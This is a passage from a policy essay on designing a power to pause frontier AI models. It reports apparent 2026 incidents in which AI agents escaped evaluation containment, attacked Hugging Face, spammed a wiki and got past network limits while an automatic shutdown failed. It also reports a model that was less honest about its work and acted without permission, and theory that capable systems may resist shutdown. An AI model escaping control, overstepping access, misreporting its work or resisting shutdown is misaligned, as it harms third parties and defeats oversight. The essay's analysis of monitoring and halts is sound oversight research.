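Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, shut the intruders out before it knew who they belonged to. According to Scientific American, OpenAI said it had discovered its part in the attack "after investigating".

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before the breach. During the July evaluation, on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

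OpenAI's staff could have ended the episode by ending the evaluation. Hugging Face could only block access to its own systems, which did not protect the other companies, because the attack involved compromised accounts at four services. Indonesia's block on Grok in January likewise applied only within Indonesia. The published dates do not show how long OpenAI's agents kept running after Hugging Face shut them out.

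Volunteers had even less control over another incident. Fortune (2026), citing research by a group called the Nightingale collective, reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the agents kept trying to post. The moderators had formal power over their own site, but an agent can return faster than a volunteer can delete, and only OpenAI could stop the posting at its source.

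### OpenAI pauses its own research

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each workload separately and resumed it only after judging that this was safe. OpenAI gave this account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

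In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. ABC News reported that the pause was about to begin, but OpenAI described it in the past tense, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dated it to late July. The public therefore probably learned of the pause after it had ended. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

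OpenAI also reported a halt that summer that was not prompted by the attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few staff were using a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited access. It published the paper on 20 July, the same day that, by Kahn's account, it discovered a swarm of its agents attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut the swarm down.

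### Slowing Astra on a suspicion

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model in development, had critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, expanded testing, and slowed development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, so the government neither ordered nor requested it.

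The authority came from OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose "Critical" threshold applies even to models still in development. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra had reached that threshold, and concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

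OpenAI acted on a suspicion of danger without waiting for proof, as the FAA had with the 737 MAX. Three weeks later, the suspicion turned out to be right. Of the company's halts, this is the clearest case of a warning leading to action before any harm. The decision was easier than the FAA's because nobody outside the company was using Astra, so customers lost nothing, and the work slowed without stopping.

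That month Anthropic, by contrast, argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against Anthropic's argument because they lasted about two weeks each, which is too short to show whether a company would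 accept a long pause while its rivals caught up.

### The new rule for on-call staff

OpenAI's August post also described changes to who may stop a run and on what evidence. Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The new system checks all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

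Under OpenAI's August rule, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In July, on-call staff had looked at the evaluation and seen no need to stop it. The August rule also lets the people watching the system order a halt without waiting for an executive. California's refinery rules give a unit's operator similar authority.

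This ability is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

### Two and a half hours on 20 September

The first serious test of the rule came 33 days after OpenAI announced it. On 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to be offline got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. OpenAI's incident report, as relayed in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), sets out the timing:

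1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
2. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
3. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run, but it failed.
4. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

Detection worked well, taking half the time OpenAI had allowed itself, but staff were slow to stop the run after the alert. If this was one of the alerts that start the 30-minute clock, they overran the limit by about two hours. TechSpot does not explain why the person who acknowledged the alert left the run going. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, in which case the automation slowed the human backup.

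OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a replacement: a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the person who acknowledged the alert on 20 September had ordered such a stop at that moment, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the trouble began. It actually lasted up to about two hours and 48 minutes.

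That comparison makes the new system look better than it may be, because the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. On 20 September, nobody is known to have decided anything for two and a half hours. A more relevant change is that Control Room stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails, so a broken shutdown mechanism would end a run instead of letting it continue. People still need time to decide, and the only published limit on that time is the 30 minutes in the August rule.

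The time between an order to halt and its effect varies widely in these cases. Anthropic had 90 minutes for a worldwide withdrawal, and OpenAI took about a day to restore an older version of GPT-4o. Grounding an airliner takes a few hours, but the delay hardly matters because the danger is another crash weeks or months later. An AI agent on the internet can do much of its damage in the first hour, so a slow halt may prevent little of it.

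### The second pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own system again to look for others. Micah Carroll, who leads part of its preparedness work, wrote that all use of those models to produce output "remains stopped" until the company had hardened its systems further. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, and to start a new run with better alignment, meaning that the new model should more reliably do what people intend.

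OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September. Press reports, including The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), described it as a decision made that day, hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents involving government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Carroll's word "remains" fits the earlier date. If that date is right, the escape triggered the pause rather than the bad publicity, and the public heard of the pause five days after it began.

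OpenAI had ended the first pause after strengthening the environments in which it tests models, but a model got past those improvements about a month after OpenAI announced them. As with the 737 MAX, the people who made the repair did not find every problem when they tested it. But the FAA inspected Boeing's work before the aircraft flew again, while OpenAI set its own restart conditions and decided when it had met them, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also said it expected to pause again.

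On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a firmer condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treated full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. In November it introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

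No government imposed any of this. President Trump told reporters around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although his administration had halted two of Anthropic's models in June.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

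Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

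Staff had doubts before the GPT-4o launch too, and OpenAI overrode them. By 2026 the company had tests that measured the behaviour its researchers were worried about, so they had figures to support their doubts. The announcement also came three days after OpenAI had disclosed another escape, when a launch would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling because it expected its next models to be more capable anyway. Nothing published so far shows which of these reasons mattered most, so the decision is only modest evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model it could not quickly replace.

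### Who at OpenAI decided

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The decision to slow Astra should therefore have belonged to the leadership.

In its August post, OpenAI did not say who decided on the summer pause or mention the board committee. Press accounts attribute the other halts to the company as a whole. Jain explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Carroll explained the September stoppage, but this does not show that either of them made the decision. There is no public evidence that the committee, which has the authority to delay a release, ordered any of these halts.

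That silence is hard to interpret. If managers halt a model on their own, the committee has no reason to step in, and the arrangement may be working as its designers hoped. The managers may also have acted because they knew the committee would object, or the committee may have learned of the decisions afterwards.

### Warning intervals of hours and weeks

| What stopped | Holder of formal power | First documented warning | Halt | Interval |
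|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Testers' doubts, before 25 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | More than 3 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Demonstrated bypass, date not public | 12 June 2026 | Unknown, but the halt came 3 days after Fable 5's release |
| Agents attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI | Internal team's observations, about a month before the July evaluation | 20 July 2026, by Kahn's account | More than a month |
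| Astra's development (slowed) | OpenAI | Internal evaluations in the preceding days | 7 August 2026 | Days |
| Research model's run | OpenAI | Automatic alert, 20 September 2026 | Same day | About 2 and a half hours |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | OpenAI | Researchers' concerns, date not public | 28 September 2026 | Unknown |

The interval was about nine years or more for GM's ignition switch and the Dutch childcare benefits. Part of the difference is real. OpenAI runs its own models and can stop them without anyone else's consent. In most of these cases it had not yet released the model, so a halt delayed its work but lost it no customers. Automatic monitoring also gives the company a record of exactly when a warning arrived, which GM's committees never had.

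Some of the difference comes from how recent the AI cases are. The long intervals at GM and in the Netherlands came to light only after investigators had read years of internal records, and nobody has done that for an AI company. If OpenAI received an earlier warning in any of its cases and never disclosed it, the interval in that case would be longer. Outside investigators helped document the only long interval in the table.

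### What the disclosures leave out

OpenAI's accounts have changed as outsiders learned more. It first described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a single system pursuing its test objective. According to later reports, there were about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, a day after outside researchers published it, and admitted that it had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

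The company has since disclosed many incidents it could have kept private, including the failed shutdown of 20 September, which reflects badly on it. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be frank. But the company decides when to publish, and readers cannot tell whether its list is complete. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about this.

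For the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. Their report therefore helps establish what the agents did, but it cannot show who received the earlier warnings or why on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The House committee's staff needed interviews and internal records to answer similar questions about the FAA.

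Unnamed sources leave some gaps. The White House official who said that OpenAI had volunteered its plans for Astra may have been right, but nobody can ask how the official knew or whether someone had applied pressure first. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra are also anonymous in Zeff's account, so it is unclear how senior they were, when they first objected and whether any manager argued for releasing the model anyway. TechSpot reported in September that the US Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack. A congressional committee can subpoena the messages that would answer such questions, as the House committee did with Boeing.

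## Designing a power to pause frontier AI releases

In most of the older cases, the holder of the formal power to halt received a warning long before the halt, and someone without that power forced the decision. Where a case had several holders, the interval between warning and halt starts at the earliest documented warning that any of them received.

| Case | Formal holder | Who knew | Trigger | Who brought the halt about | Warning interval |
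|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA | FAA risk staff, Boeing | Data matching the two crashes | FAA, after foreign regulators and airlines | 92 days |
| Vioxx | Merck | Merck, FDA | Trial monitors' advice | The monitors, then Merck | 4 years 6 months |
| GM ignition switch | GM, NHTSA | GM engineers and lawyers | Comparison of an old and a new switch | A bereaved family's investigator and lawyer, then GM | 9 years 2 months |
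| Cruise | Cruise, California's DMV | More than 100 staff | The undisclosed dragging | DMV, then Cruise | 21 days |
| Robodebt | Ministers, two departments | Departmental lawyers | Solicitor-General's opinion | Two claimants, then the minister | Nearly 5 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Benefits department, ministers, parliament, Council of State | Officials in two ministries | April 2019 ruling | Judges, then two state secretaries | About 10 years |
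| MiDAS | Agency director | Agency staff | Staff warnings | The director | 4 to 22 months |
| Arkansas home care | State department | Recipients and their lawyers | Court order | A judge | At least 6 months |
| SyRI | Dutch government | Campaign groups | Court judgment | The Hague District Court | 13 to 25 months |
| Horizon prosecutions | Post Office | Its lawyers, a Fujitsu engineer | Probably a barrister's advice | Post Office | 2 to 10 years |
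| Facebook in Myanmar | Facebook | Local groups | Probably the UN findings | Facebook | About 6 years |
| Instagram surgery filters | Zuckerberg | Safety staff, Zuckerberg | Not public | Instagram, until Zuckerberg lifted the ban | Unknown |
| Grok image editing | X, xAI | Researchers, users | Probably government pressure | X, and Apple for the iPhone app | 9 days |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Expert testers | Users' complaints | OpenAI | More than 3 days |
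| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, Anthropic | Not public | Demonstrated bypass | US government | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Not public | Government request | US government, without an order | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | An OpenAI team | Detection of the intrusion | Hugging Face for its own systems, OpenAI for the agents | More than a month |
| Astra (slowed) | OpenAI | OpenAI's evaluators | Internal evaluations | OpenAI | Days |
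| Research model, 20 September | OpenAI | The person who acknowledged the alert | Automatic alert | OpenAI staff, by hand | 2 and a half hours |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI researchers | Internal tests | OpenAI | Unknown |

Somebody nearly always knew about the problem early. At GM and in the Australian and Dutch benefits systems, people who understood the problem worked for an organisation that could have stopped it, yet the halt took between five and ten years. The delay usually ended when someone who did not answer to whoever held the power to halt produced evidence or forced a ruling, as Merck's trial monitors and the Robodebt claimants did.

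Some cases don't fit. Michigan's director switched off automatic fraud findings after her staff warned her, and OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own tests. Zuckerberg allowed the surgery filters despite his staff's assessment of the risk, and the US government halted two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence.

A power to pause therefore has to work when its holder lacks the relevant information, when the holder has it but would rather not act, and when the holder acts on bad grounds. Fixing one of these faults can make another worse.

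### One holder or several

The Dutch benefits scandal, in which each institution left the decision to another, is the best argument for giving the power to pause releases to a single holder. Every agency head in Korea holds the country's emergency power, so each could likewise leave the decision to another.

The 737 MAX grounding supports giving several bodies the power to halt. China's regulator could ground the aircraft without anyone's consent, and did so while the FAA was still asking for data. But each aviation regulator was responsible for its own airspace, whereas the Dutch institutions shared responsibility for one rule. Giving more bodies the power helps most when each has a task that nobody else will do.

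Giving several offices the power to halt a release makes mistaken halts more likely. For example, if five offices each had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly halting a given release, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. One way to limit this risk is to give a single public office a deadline to decide and let a second body act only if the first misses it. The developer would keep its own power to stop at any point.

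### Approval before release or a halt afterwards

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were inadequate and told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly, while the company complained to her superiors.

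In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage. She asked for more evidence about the nerve damage, and then about the drug's safety in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz connected thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it. Richardson-Merrell dropped its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

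Kelsey could withhold approval of the drug without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the company had to show that it was safe. The FAA, by contrast, waited for proof that the 737 MAX was dangerous before grounding it.

Requiring approval before release does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX but let Boeing employees approve the part that failed, the FDA approved Vioxx, and an Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt. Approval works when the person giving it examines the evidence herself and can withstand pressure to hurry.

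Kelsey's power also did not cover unapproved drugs that companies handed out for testing. Richardson-Merrell gave more than two million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, and some American children were born with defects because their mothers took the drug. An office that approves only AI releases would likewise have missed the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its approval would have to cover the riskiest tests, such as those in which a model with hacking skills could reach the internet.

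Requiring approval for every small update would overwhelm the office reviewing them, but updates can also cause problems, as when one made GPT-4o flatter users. The best approach is probably to require approval before a developer releases a new frontier model or publishes a model's weights, and to let the office halt updates after their release.

### Getting evidence to the holder unfiltered

Merck's monitors saw the trial results before anyone could edit them, whereas Boeing and Human Services kept awkward facts from the people whose approval they needed.

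AI companies publish a lot about their models, but they choose what to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this in September 2026, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's 2026 critique, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

His remedy, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same continuing access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to the arrangement and had begun working with evaluators by November.

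Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict the bank, whereas these evaluators would check and report but have no power to halt. Their findings would carry more weight if a public office received them unedited at the same time as the company, and if the company could not dismiss evaluators for unwelcome findings. Even then, people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions.

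### What happens if nobody decides

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object, so one distracted official could have let thalidomide go on sale. Congress changed the law in October 1962, and companies must now wait for the FDA to approve a new drug. OpenAI's rule for alerts is similar, in that staff should pause the run if they are still unsure after 30 minutes.

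Robodebt shows the danger of letting a paused system restart by default. Human Services paused income averaging in 2017, then resumed it without anyone having to show that it was lawful.

Halting by default can harm people too, like the Arkansas applicants who waited for care while the algorithm was out of use. It also lets an official who dislikes a product block it by doing nothing. A holding period should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the office renews it and publishes its reasons. During the holding period, hospitals and emergency services that already depend on an earlier model could keep using it.

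### Protecting people who raise alarms

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Fear of speaking up clearly matters, since few of Golightly's subordinates dared bring her bad news. But many people in these cases did raise alarms, and their superiors ignored them. Edward Pierson's warnings reached Boeing's chief executive and board, and Cruise's engineers put their question directly to the two executives who could ground the fleet.

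They needed someone with power to have a duty to answer them, and protection against dismissal would have changed little. A company could require a written reply to any safety objection before a release, and send unresolved objections to its board committee and the public office. Otherwise staff may conclude that they have to leave to be heard. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the major labs of reckless racing. Researchers who have left can warn the public, but they no longer see new results.

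The main drawback of a power to pause releases is false alarms. Companies can limit the disruption by letting staff order short, local stops and reserving longer ones for the office.

### Drills

A halt mechanism may not work if it has not been tested. Nobody had to prove beforehand that OpenAI's automatic shutdown would end a run, or that Anthropic could withdraw a model only from foreign nationals, and both measures failed when they were needed.

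Unlike a train or a chemical plant, an AI system may resist being stopped. Perez reviews theoretical work suggesting that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Perez concludes that the means of stopping a system should not depend on its cooperation.

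A useful drill would disable the automatic shutdown and measure the time from an order until the last copy stops producing output. It would also test partial stops, such as withdrawing a model from one country. The public office should choose the date and see the result. Companies would object to interrupting customers, but they can run most drills on internal systems and occasionally use a small share of live traffic. No drill fully reproduces a model that is trying to evade shutdown, so a pass is weaker evidence about a real shutdown than a failure is.

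### Restart conditions

Anthropic's restart condition covered only one bypass, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. The FAA's process for the 737 MAX is the better model, despite Boeing's influence on some of the retesting.

A halt order should name the kind of fault and the evidence that would show it is gone, and someone other than the developer should judge that evidence. A condition such as "until the model is safe" would let an office prolong a pause indefinitely, because nobody can show that a model is safe in every respect.

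### When the halt itself is wrong

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. In late May the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply boats, sued.

On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He held that Interior had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why one rig's failure made every deepwater rig an imminent danger. The department had also published a safety report that wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Officials, like companies, can filter evidence to get the decision they want on a halt.

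Salazar issued a new moratorium 20 days later, with fuller reasons and different criteria, and lifted it on 12 October. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because the second moratorium had not breached the terms of his order. Arkansas's department avoided a contempt finding for much the same reason.

A government study in September 2010 estimated that the moratorium would temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The economic harm continued after the ban ended. Interior did not approve a new permit for the kind of drilling it had stopped until 28 February 2011, after Feldman had ordered it to decide several delayed applications within 30 days.

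Feldman ruled on the department's reasons and did not find that the rigs were safe. In January 2011 a presidential commission concluded that the causes of the blowout were systemic and might well recur, which supports the decision to halt. A halt can be sensible even when the official who orders it explains it badly.

An AI pause needs the same kind of review, but faster. The office should publish its reasons within days, keep dangerous technical details in a sealed annex for the judge, and let the developer challenge the order while it stays in force. Compensating developers for wrongful halts would be fair, but the prospect of a very large bill could deter officials from ordering justified ones. A compensation fund paid for by the industry might address both concerns.

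### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares the harm that a pause would probably prevent with what the pause would cost:

- pause if probability of the fault × harm per day × days needed to find out > cost of pausing

The rule assumes that the investigation takes the same time whether or not the model is running. In an invented example, testers suspect that a new model helps criminals break into banks. If they are right, the model causes $40 million of harm each day it runs. They need 14 days to find out, and withholding the model for that time costs $20 million.

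- Harm if the fault is real: $40 million × 14 = $560 million
- Expected harm at a probability of 5%: $28 million, so pause
- Expected harm at a probability of 2%: $11.2 million, so carry on
- Break-even probability: $20 million ÷ $560 million, or about 3.6%

Suppose the evaluators estimate 5% and the company estimates 2%. They agree on everything else but still reach opposite decisions, and they cannot use the formula to determine which estimate is right. The FAA faced a similar dispute over its assumption that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

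Extreme harms make this worse. Amodei worries that a future swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the figure were $300 billion, even a one-in-10,000 chance of it during the 14 days would add $30 million to the expected harm, enough on its own to justify the pause. A one-in-100,000 chance would add only $3 million, which is not enough. Testing can hardly distinguish between these two probabilities. Even if each trial accurately reproduced real use, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

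The rule is still useful for showing what people disagree about and why they should settle in advance who estimates the probability. The estimator should not be someone who would lose from a pause. If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point and the pause is short and reversible, the decision should follow the more cautious estimate. Companies have not prepared for this. All 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

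### Three proposals

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is one of the first plans for halting AI models already in use. It lists five responses: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting what it can do, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. Companies have since used most of them. The plan borrows four stages from cybersecurity: preparing, monitoring, acting and following up. Preparation includes deciding who may order a halt and arranging substitutes for customers who depend on the model. The plan leaves the decision with the company, even though the paper lists lost revenue and competition among the obstacles.

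Perez (2026) wants the law to remove some of that discretion. He proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone can halt it. In an emergency, public authorities could also order infrastructure providers, such as the cloud companies whose computers the agent uses, to stop it. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. In case a stop fails, he proposes backup channels and ways to contain and repair the damage. The emergency power would help when a developer hesitates, as OpenAI did in July, but a clumsy order could cut off unrelated customers. Perez is mainly concerned with systems already running, so his reforms would complement a power to block releases.

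Amodei's plan is mostly about speed, and he stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants embedded evaluators first, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then government efforts to reach agreements with authoritarian states. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

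Shared checkpoints need a measurement that every company accepts. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed to drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Companies would also enforce the limit on themselves.

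Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but other responses were less favorable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but thought Anthropic's best practice was still badly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal.

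These disagreements are mainly about development. An office could hold back one dangerous model under any of the three plans, and under Lifland's.

### Objections

A government could misuse a power to pause AI releases for political ends, such as punishing a company it dislikes. Myanmar's army, for example, blocked Facebook to silence its opponents. The June 2026 directive adds to this worry because outsiders cannot check its reasons. But refusing to legislate did not prevent that directive, which officials issued under an export-control power with no published test or time limit. A statute with narrow grounds, an expiry date and quick court review would probably restrain them more. Trump's September accord with the AI companies took the other course, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised as "police yourselves".

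Altman told OpenAI's staff that competitors might refuse to join a slowdown. This objection is strong against a long halt to development but much weaker against delaying one release by two weeks. But if rivals already offer the same dangerous ability, so that a pause prevents only a quarter of the harm, the break-even probability in the invented example rises from 3.6% to about 14%. Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Lifland accepts that the American lead over China is too short for the slowdown he wants, so he thinks an international agreement is necessary.

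**Antitrust law.** On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their agreement to slow down broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had said that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

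The objection applies to voluntary pacts between rivals. It does not apply to a company that pauses on its own or obeys a public order, because neither requires an agreement with a rival. The plaintiffs stress that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. The lawsuit is therefore a reason to give a public body the power to pause releases instead of relying on a pact between companies.

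Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying useful AI could lead to similar deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug law Congress passed after thalidomide had done patients more harm than good by keeping new medicines from them. Inquiries seldom examine deaths caused by delay, so an official who fears blame will tend to underestimate them. The office should have to publish its estimate of the harm each pause does, including to patients and other users, and justify the pause again at every renewal.

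O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with published weights from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A regulator could still slow the spread of the weights by ordering a website to remove the file. A halt after release may be enough for many hosted models, but it can never be enough for published weights. The case for requiring approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer, is therefore much stronger when the weights will be published.
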